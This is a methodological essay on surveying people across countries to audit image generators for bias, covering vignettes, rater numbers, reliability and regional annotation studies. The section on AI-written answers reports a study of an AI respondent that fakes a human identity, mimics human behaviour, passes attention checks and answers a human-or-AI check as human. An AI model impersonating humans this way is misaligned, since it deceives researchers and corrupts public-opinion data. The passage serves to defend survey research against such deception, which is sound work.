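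An audit of what viewers see should ask respondents for their own views. Asking what their neighbors think is useful when people may be reluctant to admit a prejudice, or when the audit concerns a stereotype that people know about without believing it. But respondents have to guess their neighbors' views and may guess wrong. Asking about neighbors can also hide differences between groups. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters about harmful images, Black and White raters differed less about the harm to others than about the harm to themselves.

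The defined criterion instead sets the standard of cleanliness for respondents, so their answers can show whether ordinary people see the same dirt as the audit's trained coders. If they do, but still disagree with the coders about how clean the figure looks, the two groups have different standards.

Translation can change a question's meaning without anyone noticing. "Clean" can be translated into Spanish as *limpio* or as *aseado*, but *aseado* also suggests neat grooming, so using it could lower the Spanish scores of people with untidy hair. Two translators should work independently and compare their versions, and a third person should translate the result back into English. Back-translation could still miss the problem, because *aseado* could well come back as "clean", so the auditor should also interview a few people in each country about what they understood.

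The auditor can also test the translation directly by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to one language or the other and having them rate the same pictures. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, a consistent gap between their ratings suggests that the wording caused it.

### Scale order and response style

The direction of a scale can affect the answers. In the experiment by Barrett and colleagues, 165 people each judged the skin tone of six pictures, which showed either faces or skin conditions. They marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous scale, and the width of the range showed how unsure they were. The scale ran either from light to dark or from dark to light, with color samples from one of two standard palettes underneath.

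People generally gave narrower ranges when the scale started at the dark end, except for skin-condition pictures with the Fitzpatrick palette. The researchers suggest that the less familiar order made people think harder, or that it suited a mostly light-skinned group who had to set the lower limit first. The scale's direction did not significantly affect agreement between people, but the type of picture did, and agreement was higher for faces. For an audit, the simplest precaution is to give half the respondents in each country a scale from filthy to spotless and the other half the reverse.

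People also differ in how they use any scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) mention two well-known habits, agreeing with whatever the question proposes and choosing the ends of the scale. "Do you agree that this person looks dirty?" encourages people to agree, so a question that names both ends of the scale is better.

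The second habit is harder to prevent. Suppose two populations see three pictures in the same way, but one rates them 1, 3 and 5 while the other rates them 2, 3 and 4. Both average 3, but the gap between the dirtiest and cleanest figures is four points in the first population and two in the second. A generator would therefore seem twice as biased when judged by the first population's ratings.

Paired comparisons avoid the problem because respondents only choose which of two figures looks cleaner. However, the scores are meaningful only for that set of pictures and that group of respondents. Even if every figure looks filthy, one will still rank as the cleanest.

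### Anchoring vignettes

Two people can also use the same words to mean different amounts. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that looks moderate to a Yemeni and destitute to a Kuwaiti. King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to measure such differences. Respondents answer the main question and then rate several invented people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same invented people, so differences in these ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

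King's team tested this with a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The vignettes described people without clean drinking water. They ranged from Alison, whose neighbors were about to elect a candidate who had promised to help, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

In the raw answers, 430 people in two Chinese provinces reported having more say in government than 551 people in three Mexican provinces did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes.

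An auditor can adapt this to cleanliness by treating the picture as the main question. The vignettes might describe Carl, who hasn't washed for a week and has stained clothes, Ben, who has soil on his hands from an hour of gardening, and Ana, who has just showered and put on fresh clothes. If $y$ is a viewer's rating of the picture and $z_1<z_2<z_3$ are the same viewer's ratings of Carl, Ben and Ana, the corrected score is

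$$C=\begin{cases}1 & y<z_1\\ 2 & y=z_1\\ 3 & z_1<y<z_2\\ 4 & y=z_2\\ 5 & z_2<y<z_3\\ 6 & y=z_3\\ 7 & y>z_3.\end{cases}$$

Here are three viewers of the man in ripped jeans, all using the scale from 1 (filthy) to 5 (spotless):

| Viewer | Picture | Carl | Ben | Ana | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

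The first two viewers rate the picture differently, but both find the man exactly as clean as Ben. Their ratings differ because the second viewer has a stricter standard. The third viewer gives the same raw rating as the second but uses the scale like the first, and so sees the man as dirtier than Ben. This viewer perceives the man differently, perhaps because they take the holes as a sign of neglect.

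The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for the main question and the vignettes. This could fail in an audit if people judge a face they can see more harshly than a written description. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, apart from random error. If people in one country don't count garden soil as dirt, Ben's vignette no longer marks the same point on the scale for everyone. The vignettes should therefore describe only dirt and leave out jobs, income and torn clothes.

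King and colleagues recommend asking the main question first, showing the vignettes in random order, and giving the invented people names that suit the respondent's culture and sex. Respondents who give two vignettes the same rating, or rank them in an unexpected order, provide less information. This will happen often on a five-point scale, so the auditor should test more vignettes than the survey needs and keep those that most people can tell apart. To save money, the auditor can ask only a random subset of respondents about the vignettes and use a statistical model to estimate how each type of respondent uses the scale.

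The choice between raw and corrected scores depends on what the auditor is claiming. If the claim is that Koreans would call this man unclean, the raw ratings are the right ones to report, because a strict Korean standard of cleanliness is part of that judgment. If the claim is that Koreans and Americans see different things in the picture, the auditor should first correct for the difference in standards.

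### How many ratings each picture needs

Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*, measured how many ratings a picture of a street needs. They had 309 students at a university in Singapore judge 90 pictures from Lima, Amsterdam and Athens on six traits, such as how safe, beautiful or wealthy the street looked. Some questions used a five-point scale and others asked students to choose between two pictures. Each picture received about 63 ratings on the scale and 92 in the comparisons.

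The researchers then drew two separate sets of ratings for each picture, computed its score from each set, and squared the correlation between the two sets of scores. They repeated this 200 times for sets of different sizes and noted the size at which the result reached 0.8.

| Method | Ratings needed for the easiest trait | Ratings needed for all six traits |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 12 | 19 |
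| Paired comparison, scored by wins and losses | 22 | 29 |
| Paired comparison, scored by the TrueSkill ranking algorithm | 29 | 37 |

Gu's team recommends at least 12 ratings per picture on a scale and 22 in paired comparisons. These minimums come from beauty, the easiest trait. Wealth needed more ratings on the five-point scale, probably because the students had no common standard for it. Nobody has measured how many ratings cleanliness needs in generated people, so 19 is a safer starting point than 12. The team found similar numbers for paired comparisons in the five-country survey of streets by Quintana and colleagues, which suggests the results apply beyond students in Singapore.

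The team prefers paired comparisons when there is enough money and time, because they gave more stable scores. Each comparison involves two pictures, so rating each of 100 pictures 22 times takes 1,100 comparisons, about the same as 1,200 ratings on a scale. But comparisons are slower, and the scale is better for estimating how many figures look dirty.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a more general answer. If $r$ is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the correlation between two people's ratings of the same set of pictures, then the reliability of an average of $n$ ratings is

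$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a single-rating reliability of 0.3, ten ratings together have a reliability of (10 × 0.3)/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3/3.7, or about 0.81. The street study's figure of 19 ratings is higher because that study squared the correlation. A squared correlation of 0.8 is a correlation of 0.89, which takes about 20 ratings to reach when $r=0.3$.

An auditor can estimate $r$ from a pilot, but the pilot pictures must resemble the final ones. Suppose the pictures' true cleanliness scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and individual ratings of the same picture have a standard deviation of one point. Then $r$ is 0.65²/(0.65² + 1²), or about 0.3. If the pictures differ only half as much, $r$ falls to about 0.1, and the average of ten ratings has a reliability of only about 0.5, even though the raters are just as careful.

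None of this helps with a bias that the respondents share. With a shared bias $b$ and independent random errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ ratings misses the true score by $b+\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average random error. Squaring this gives $b^2+2b\bar e+\bar e^2$. The middle term is zero on average, so the expected squared error is

$$E\big[(\bar c-t)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

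The table uses a shared bias of half a point and a random error of one point.

| Ratings per picture | Reliability, if $r=0.3$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Going from ten ratings to a thousand makes reliability almost perfect, but the typical error only falls from about 0.6 points to 0.5. By then, recruiting ten people from a group the sample had missed would be far more useful.

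### More pictures or more respondents

With a fixed number of ratings to pay for, the auditor can have many pictures judged by a few people each, or a few pictures judged by many. If the aim is the average score for a prompt, more pictures are better. With $N$ pictures and $K$ ratings of each, the standard error of that average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NK}},$$

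where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the pictures' true scores. For a budget of 1,000 ratings and the same numbers as before ($\sigma_p=0.65$ and $\sigma=1$), this gives:

| Pictures | Ratings of each | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.15 |

Extra respondents can't make up for a small sample of pictures. In the KAIST study, each adjective had 16 pictures per prompt type. With these numbers, the standard error for such a set couldn't fall below 0.16 points, however many people rated it.

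*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of AI systems were consistently more stable when based on one rating per document than on two ratings for each of half as many documents.

Other aims require more respondents per picture. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used five sets of human judgments of text to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one that matched human answers and one with some added noise. They looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the models apart. In every set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the models, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items are generally better if only the majority answer matters,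 but that capturing the range of opinion takes more raters.

An auditor who asks whether populations disagree about particular pictures needs more than a few raters for each picture. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that for about a quarter of its chatbot conversations, raters were almost evenly split over whether the conversation was safe, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. When opinion is evenly split, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the survey will miss the disagreement.

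The calculations so far treat every rating as independent, which is wrong when one person rates many pictures. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real data that identified each rater across items. In one dataset of social media comments, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

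For the same number of ratings, the audit's estimate is more precise when more people contribute. Suppose a quarter of the random variance comes from some people rating consistently more strictly than others. If 1,000 people rate one picture each, the standard error is 0.04 points. If 100 people rate ten each, it is 0.06. If ten people rate 100 each, it is 0.16, because one unusually strict person affects a tenth of the data. Each respondent should also see pictures from every prompt, so that differences in strictness largely cancel out when the auditor compares prompts.

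A sensible compromise is to collect one or two ratings for every picture in the audit and about 20 ratings from each population for a random subset of 100. The subset requires 2,000 ratings per country. At 30 pictures per person, 67 respondents could supply them, but 67 people are a thin sample of a country. It would be better to recruit 200 and show each of them ten pictures. (The total cost also depends on how the survey fits with the coders' work.)

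### Careless answers and honest dissent

Some opt-in respondents click through surveys for the money. In 2020, Pew Research Center found that about 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. This matters most for rare traits. Suppose 4% of genuine respondents think a figure looks dirty, and 5% of the sample are bogus and answer "yes" to everything. The measured rate will be 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%, more than twice the true rate. If half of the genuine respondents thought so, the measured rate would be 52.5%, close to the true 50%.

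This may have happened to a poll by *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov, which reported in December 2023 that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked five of the same questions, with the same wording, to 5,140 adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) concluded that the original result was almost certainly wrong.

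Attention checks catch some of these respondents. Notes on *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* report that two simple checks at the start of a survey substantially improved the quality of the answers without making the samples less representative. A good check is a question whose answer no honest person would dispute, such as whether a picture shows a person or a bicycle. "Is this man dirty?" is a bad check even for a picture of a man covered in soot, because a miner's family may not think of coal dust as dirt.

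Raters who disagree with everyone else may be careless or may simply hold unusual opinions, and excluding them can remove both kinds. Gu and colleagues dropped the quarter of their raters who agreed least with the others. The remaining raters were more consistent with their own earlier answers when they repeated the survey ten days later, so the filter probably removed some careless people.

Suppose 80 of 100 respondents rate the man in ripped jeans 2, and the other 20, who come from a community where such jeans are normal, rate him 4. The average is 2.4. A filter that drops the 25 least typical respondents removes all 20 people from that community, and the average falls to 2. The remaining respondents agree perfectly, but the survey no longer includes people whose views it was supposed to include.

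Repeated pictures are a fairer test, because someone who honestly disagrees with the other raters should still give roughly the same answer twice. The auditor should allow for small changes. In the street study, the typical rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.52 on ordinary kappa but 0.86 on weighted kappa, because most people had moved by a point or so. The auditor should set the exclusion rules before looking at the results, and report how many people they removed from each population and what the results would be without the exclusions.

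### Answers written by AI

These checks are designed to catch careless people and crude programs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It began each survey with an invented identity, including details such as age, education and state of residence, and kept a record of its answers to avoid contradicting itself. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. When asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if an AI model, it typed 17 every time.

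The program had a language model describe pictures in words, then answered from the description. Most of the tests used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, so puzzles that are hard for AI offer little protection now.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than going undetected on a real platform, where an AI respondent would need a verified identity and a believable history, and would have to avoid the systems that look for coordinated accounts. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the results. One of the five is employed by Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction between a survey link and a real platform is sound. Westwood showed that attention checks don't stop an AI respondent, but acknowledges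 that nobody has a precise measure of how common the problem is.

Some respondents use AI to help them answer, which is a separate problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Ratings are probably less affected than answers to open-ended questions such as "What makes this person look dirty?", because clicking a number from 1 to 5 is quicker than asking a chatbot.

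In an audit across populations, AI-generated answers would lead the auditor to report a model's stereotypes as public opinion. A model answering as a Nigerian would reproduce stereotypes of what Nigerians think, and many such respondents would share the same errors. Their answers would agree well and pass the repeated-picture test, so neither check would reveal the problem.

No single defense is reliable. The auditor can use platforms that verify identities over time, ask for few written answers, and avoid revealing the hypothesis, since Westwood's program could infer it and produce answers that supported it. The strongest check is to interview a small sample in person, or recruit one by address, and compare its ratings with those from the online survey.

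### Pay and demeaning pictures

Barrett and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers $8.50 for a task of about 30 minutes, or about $17 an hour. Auditors should calculate pay from the time respondents took in a pilot, including the instructions and any screening questions. They should never pay a bonus for agreeing with the majority, because that would give respondents a reason to hide honest differences. In a survey across countries, they must also decide whether to pay the same amount everywhere or adjust for local wages. Equal pay is easier to defend, but a sum that is trivial in one country and a day's wages in another may attract different kinds of people in each.

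An audit of ugliness or dirt shows respondents pictures that may demean them. Respondents from the group depicted are the most exposed to this harm, and their judgment matters most. A warning may not be enough, since some workers in the skin tone study found the pictures of skin conditions unsettling even though the recruitment notice, instructions and consent form had all mentioned them.

The auditor can show a mild example before asking for consent, limit the number of demeaning pictures per person, and let respondents skip any picture or leave early without losing pay. If the people who find a picture most insulting skip it, the average rating comes only from those who minded it less. The auditor should therefore report the share of each population that skipped each picture, and offer "I find this picture offensive" as one of the reasons for skipping.

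## What surveys across regions have found

Some surveys across regions ask viewers what they see in a picture, such as how dark a person's skin is or which continent a street is on. Others ask whether the picture is harmful or offensive. An audit that codes ethnicity or cleanliness makes claims about what viewers see, so surveys about harm can help it only indirectly. A viewer in Ghana and a viewer in Hungary might agree that a picture shows a barefoot Black child but disagree about whether it is offensive. None of the surveys described below asked how clean a person looked, and the most detailed evidence on perceived traits is about skin tone.

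### Skin tone in five countries

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested how people in different countries judge skin tone. The team, mostly from Google, used the Monk Skin Tone scale, a row of ten color samples from very light to very dark. Ellis Monk, who created the scale, co-wrote the paper. The test used 1,515 photographs, taken in good and bad light, of 19 real people whose skin tones together cover the whole scale.

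The team began with five portrait photographers in India and five in the United States. In a pilot, dermatologists had tried to work out the skin tone under people's clothes, while photographers judged the skin they could see. The Indian and American photographers differed significantly on three of 36 pictures. For one person, whom Monk had placed at tone 6, the Indians tended to choose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans tones 5 to 7. But 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two such differences by chance, so this trial is weak evidence of a regional difference.

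In the main study, five professional annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana judged each picture, for a total of 25 ratings per picture. The ratings were very consistent within each country. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people pictured, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. It was at least 0.82 even for badly lit pictures.

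Yet ratings differed systematically between countries. A test comparing the ratings of all 19 people found a significant effect of region, and regional differences appeared again in ratings of 86,809 faces from ordinary photographs. This is compatible with high reliability within each country, because raters in one country can agree with each other and still differ from raters in another. The test doesn't show how many tones apart the countries were, so an auditor can't use it to correct other ratings.

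When the team pooled all five countries, the median rating was within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people (94.7%). Random guesses would come that close only 28% of the time. On average, the median was off by 0.78 tones. An error of that size is probably acceptable in an audit that sorts figures into light, medium and dark. An audit that tests whether a generator lightens people's skin by one tone should have the same annotators judge both sets of pictures, so that any constant error cancels out.

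These annotators were professionals trained in the Monk scale, not samples of the public in their countries. The training probably made ratings more similar across countries, so untrained respondents might differ more.

Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions, especially for difficult pictures. They derived the number of annotators from the Spearman-Brown formula, which accounts only for random error. The reason for using five regions is that annotators differ systematically between regions. They also suggest using annotators from the region where a system will operate, but say that this needs more study.

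### What a reliability of 0.9 can hide

Annotators can have a high reliability score and still often choose different tones. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had three annotators independently place 1,000 people on the Monk scale, with 100 people for each tone. The intraclass correlation was 0.939, but on average two annotators chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

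Both results are possible because reliability depends on how much the pictures differ from one another, as with the pilot pictures for a cleanliness survey. If the people pictured are spread evenly over ten tones, an intraclass correlation of 0.9 is consistent with a typical error of almost one tone.

If the same annotators judge pictures that show only tones 4, 5 and 6, the correlation falls to 0.42, even though the annotators are just as careful. Generators often return a narrow range of skin tones when the prompt doesn't mention any, so an auditor shouldn't expect the reliability reported in these studies. The share of exact matches and the typical gap in tones are easier to interpret than the correlation.

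### Why skin tone has an answer key

The comparison with Monk's labels was possible because he created the scale. Whether a cheek counts as tone 6 is partly a convention, and he is the natural person to settle it. The annotators had learned his scale, so their agreement with him shows that training can teach the convention.

According to *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, the visible tone of real skin comes from substances that absorb light, chiefly melanin and hemoglobin, and an optical sensor can measure it. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, repeated colorimeter readings had an intraclass correlation of 0.98, and two people who judged the same patients in person on the Monk scale reached a weighted kappa of 0.75.

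Researchers can also compare annotators' ratings with people's own descriptions to see where they differ. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated photographs of 90 hospital patients. They often gave darker ratings than patients who described their own skin as light, and lighter ratings than patients who described theirs as dark. Random error could produce some of this, because ratings at the end of a scale can only be wrong in one direction.

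A generated figure can't report its own skin tone, and a sensor can't measure its skin. Measuring the pixels isn't a good substitute, because pixel color depends on the light as well as the skin. Schumann's team tried matching the average skin color in their photographs to the nearest Monk tone, and the results were inaccurate even when they selected the skin by hand.

| Trait | Possible reference for a real person | Possible reference for a generated figure |
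|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | A sensor, the person's own answer, or a label from Monk | A label from Monk or from someone trained on his examples |
| Ethnicity | The person's own answer | None |
| Cleanliness | An inspection for dirt, but no standard for how clean is "clean" | Only dirt that the auditor has added to the picture |

No expert has the authority on ethnicity that Monk has on skin tone. Mucher and colleagues point out that "Hispanic" is a category of linguistic origin and that Hispanic people can have any appearance. So an expert couldn't say which generated faces are really Hispanic. For cleanliness, an auditor can paint mud onto a figure's sleeve and check whether respondents notice, but there is no reference answer for how clean a man in ripped jeans is.

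Coders also tend to agree less on traits like these. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, reports perfect agreement on gender, a kappa of 0.53 for race or ethnicity, and only 0.20 for apparent socioeconomic status. The researchers cautiously left race and socioeconomic status out of their analysis, so the study has no findings on how Sora 2 depicts two of the traits most important to bias audits.

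*SoS* (2026) asked three annotators with different cultural backgrounds to choose which of five cultures a generated image most likely belonged to. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.551. The researchers mention that the annotators were not equally familiar with the cultures listed. The options could also overlap, since one list included both "Arabic" and "Algerian". With only three annotators, the study cannot separate cultural differences from individual ones.

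This limits what auditors can take from the skin tone results, where pooling ratings from five countries brought them close to a known label. Pooling five countries' judgments of ethnicity or cleanliness gives an average opinion, and nothing shows that it is more accurate than any one country's.

### Cooking pots and streets on three continents

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, asked people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia whether pictures looked as if they came from a given region. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions, and two generators produced the others from prompts such as "car in Africa".

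The study collected more than 65,000 annotations across two tasks. In one, annotators compared pictures for similarity and visual appeal. In the other, they looked at one of 6,600 pictures and marked every region the object could be from, then did the same for the background. One annotator from each region's pool of 15 to 25 people judged each picture.

Annotators from the region where a real photograph was taken were more likely than outsiders to recognize the object and background as typical of that region. They often accepted ordinary things, such as a plain bag or a car on an unremarkable street, that outsiders could not link to the region.

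Overall results for generated pictures were mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotyped pictures that people from the region rejected. They accepted rural scenes and crude buildings as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia, and meals of meat and potatoes as typical of Europe. In a follow-up survey, an annotator in Southeast Asia said that a European place would look "classy or elegant", while one in Europe said that African houses "were not developed". Some annotators searched Google for comparison pictures, so they may also have brought in stereotypes from the web.

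The evidence for this pattern is mostly example pictures and 23 survey responses, so nobody knows how common it is. The pattern is still plausible because people who have never seen an ordinary street in Nairobi have to judge from the pictures of Africa they have seen.

If the pattern holds, surveying a wider crowd can make an audit worse. Suppose a generator produces a picture of a mud hut for the prompt "a home in Kenya", and 20% of Kenyans but 70% of people elsewhere consider the picture typical. A survey of 100 Kenyans would give a result of 20%. Adding 400 people from other countries would raise the result to 60%. The larger survey has less random error, but it mostly measures how people outside Kenya imagine homes there.

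Something similar could happen with cleanliness. People who associate Lagos with poverty might see dirt on a street vendor where people in Lagos see a brown apron. This is only an inference from Hall's results, because the study deliberately avoided pictures of people and did not ask about dirt.

Outsiders' answers are still useful when the auditor reports them separately. Hall and colleagues recommend surveying people both inside and outside a region, since a gap between the two groups' answers can reveal a stereotype. In the example, the auditor would learn more from the gap of 50 percentage points than from either share alone.

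### What one annotator per region cannot show

With one annotator per region, we can learn almost nothing about the regions from a disagreement about a single picture. Suppose 30% of people in each of two regions would accept a certain picture. Two people chosen at random, one from each region, would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the regions don't differ. Hall's annotators sometimes disagreed even with people in their own region about whether a real photograph showed a cooking pot.

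Averaging over thousands of pictures removes much of this noise, but the averages still depend on which annotators were in the pool. Suppose annotators' acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average for a pool of 20 annotators then has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the difference between two regions with pools of that size has a standard error of 4.7 points. Adding pictures would not reduce these errors. The choice of annotators could easily produce a regional gap of five points, but probably not one of 20. The actual uncertainty was probably larger, because some annotators completed fewer than ten tasks and others completed hundreds.

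The regions are also broad. An annotator in Ghana counts as in-region for a picture meant to show Ethiopia, but may know little more about Ethiopian storefronts than an annotator in Portugal does. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that several annotators per region would have made the study stronger.

### East Asian users on pictures of East Asian women

Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, had East Asian participants audit generated pictures of East Asian women. They asked 20 Chinese, 7 Japanese and 9 Korean participants to each create pictures of "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The participants made 675 pictures, then said whether they saw bias in each of their own and explained why. They considered only 43.7% of the pictures satisfactory.

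The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 biases and four broader patterns.

| Pattern | Complaints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Heavy makeup, sharp cheekbones, a high nose |
| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | Revealing clothes, doll-like skin, lifeless eyes |
| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | A kimono in a playground, Chinese dress on a Japanese woman |
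| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Some complaints concern what participants saw, such as a person's ethnicity. A Japanese participant thought one face looked Thai, and a Chinese participant thought another woman looked Southeast Asian. Other complaints concern taste or offense. A Korean participant found a neckline "a bit too low", but a viewer who approved of the dress would have seen the same neckline.

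The remarks about ethnicity show what a codebook can miss. A coder using the US federal categories would record both a Thai-looking woman and a Japanese-looking woman as Asian, and would conclude that the generator had done what the user asked, even though the Japanese participant saw an error. An auditor who wants to test pictures of Japanese women therefore needs finer categories, and probably some Japanese coders.

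But people from a region aren't neutral judges of how it is depicted. The participants described fair skin as part of their ideal, and some treated tanned skin, full lips and broad smiles as signs of Westernization, though many East Asian women have tanned skin or full lips. A developer who tried to reduce bias by removing every feature the participants complained about would represent a narrower range of women and adopt one group's beauty standard.

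The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that outsiders would have missed these problems. Americans might have noticed the kimono in the playground too. Every participant judged a different set of pictures, so the study couldn't measure how much they agreed. Their average age was 23, all were college-educated, and all took part in China. The researchers told them to look for bias, which probably increased the number of complaints. A useful follow-up would show the same pictures to East Asian and American respondents and ask both groups where the woman seems to come from before mentioning bias.

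### Who counts as in-region

Newer studies often recruit only in-region respondents, but they define "in-region" differently. *CuRe* (2025) asked three crowd workers of each nationality to rate how likely it was that a generated image could be found in their country. *CultureScore* (2026), which concerns generated video, used five native residents or citizens of each of nine countries. *Jury Duty* (2026), which compared American and Chinese versions of the same concepts, used ten annotators who identified with the culture, spoke the language, and spent at least ten hours a week on the country's social media.

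A Chinese citizen who moved to Canada as a child would qualify by nationality but might not recognize a current Chinese storefront. A Canadian who has lived in Shanghai for ten years might recognize it but would not qualify. Where someone lives probably matters more than nationality in an audit of how streets and clothes look today, but identification with a group may matter more in an audit of insults to that group.

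Most of these panels are too small to represent a country. *CulturalFrames* (2025) used larger ones, with 25 to 83 annotators in each of ten countries. But 78% of the Chilean annotators were men and 68% of the Chinese annotators were women, so a difference between Chile and China could partly be a difference between men and women. Using the same gender quotas in every country would avoid this.

*Back to the Communities* (2025) shows how much a few people from one country can differ. Agreement among the Swiss evaluators ranged from perfect on some measures to worse than chance on others. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant found several pictures demeaning, partly because of how they showed double eyelids. The researchers suggest that younger Koreans may be more sensitive to pressure about looks. With only one Korean evaluator, the verdict on those pictures would have depended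 on that person's age.

In the same study, Irish participants' ratings showed fairly positive feelings about pictures of families, but their comments described small slights that added up, such as the alcoholic drinks in many of the pictures. An auditor who collected only the ratings would have missed these slights.

Some researchers send each picture only to people who know the relevant culture. In the second round of *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), annotators familiar with the language and culture judged the pictures with Chinese or Hindi prompts or cues. Their judgments are better informed, but the groups can't be compared on those pictures because each group judges different ones.

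Other researchers argue that one rater can be enough. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with two disability organizations in Kenya and one in the United States. In each, a designated leader worked with members to assemble 400 photographs of how they wanted to be shown, then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5 against that standard. The researchers say the leader's authority comes from this consultation, so the ratings don't need to come from a sample.

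For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed 14 users, with no more than two from any country. They refused to treat anyone's comments as representative of a culture because they thought this would burden people from marginalized groups with speaking for everyone like them.

The two positions are compatible because the Kenyan leaders had consulted their members and the 14 interviewees had not consulted anyone. But even a leader with a mandate can only say how the organization wants its members to appear. An auditor who wants to know whether blind people in a picture look poor to the Kenyan public still has to survey that public.

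### What surveys of harm add

Respondents to harm surveys can disagree because they saw different things or because the same thing bothered them to different degrees. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) discuss a picture generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". One annotator wrote that it showed a man covered in blood, while others pointed out that the red was supposed to be paint. A harm rating alone can't distinguish a viewer who saw blood from one who saw paint and disliked the picture anyway. Audits should therefore ask respondents what they see before asking how they feel about it.

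The comments come from the same 637 people whose harm ratings Rastogi and colleagues analyzed in the DIVE dataset, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Rastogi's team compared harm ratings by gender, age and ethnicity, and Wang's team by gender and ethnicity. Neither compared regions, and differences between ethnic groups in DIVE do not show how people from different countries would differ.

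DIVE does show how the makeup of a small panel can change its verdict. Rastogi's team simulated panels of five people from one group and compared them with panels of five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures (about one in 18) for bias when the other panels passed them as safe. The researchers had picked pictures that divided opinion, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary audit. Here too, trained raters missed many of the bias problems that diverse raters reported, but nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the gap could be due to either their training or their backgrounds.

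Wang's team found little sign that people react most strongly to pictures of their own group. Women gave higher ratings than men, and the gap was almost as large after the researchers removed 350 pictures that were sexual or about gender. Women may be more sensitive to harm in general, or they may use the scale differently, which anchoring vignettes could help to test.

Agreement among raters also depends on the type of stereotype. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), people rated how strongly generated pictures reflected a stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65 for gender and 0.37 for disability. An audit of disability stereotypes may therefore need a larger panel than an audit of gender stereotypes.

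The most useful finding in Wang and colleagues' comments for an audit of cleanliness may be about image quality. The instructions did not mention quality, yet annotators often described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distortion as a sign of pain. Respondents could just as easily mistake badly drawn skin for dirt or disease. A survey can offer "the picture is badly drawn" as a separate answer, so the auditor can check whether one generator's figures look dirtier only because it draws skin badly.

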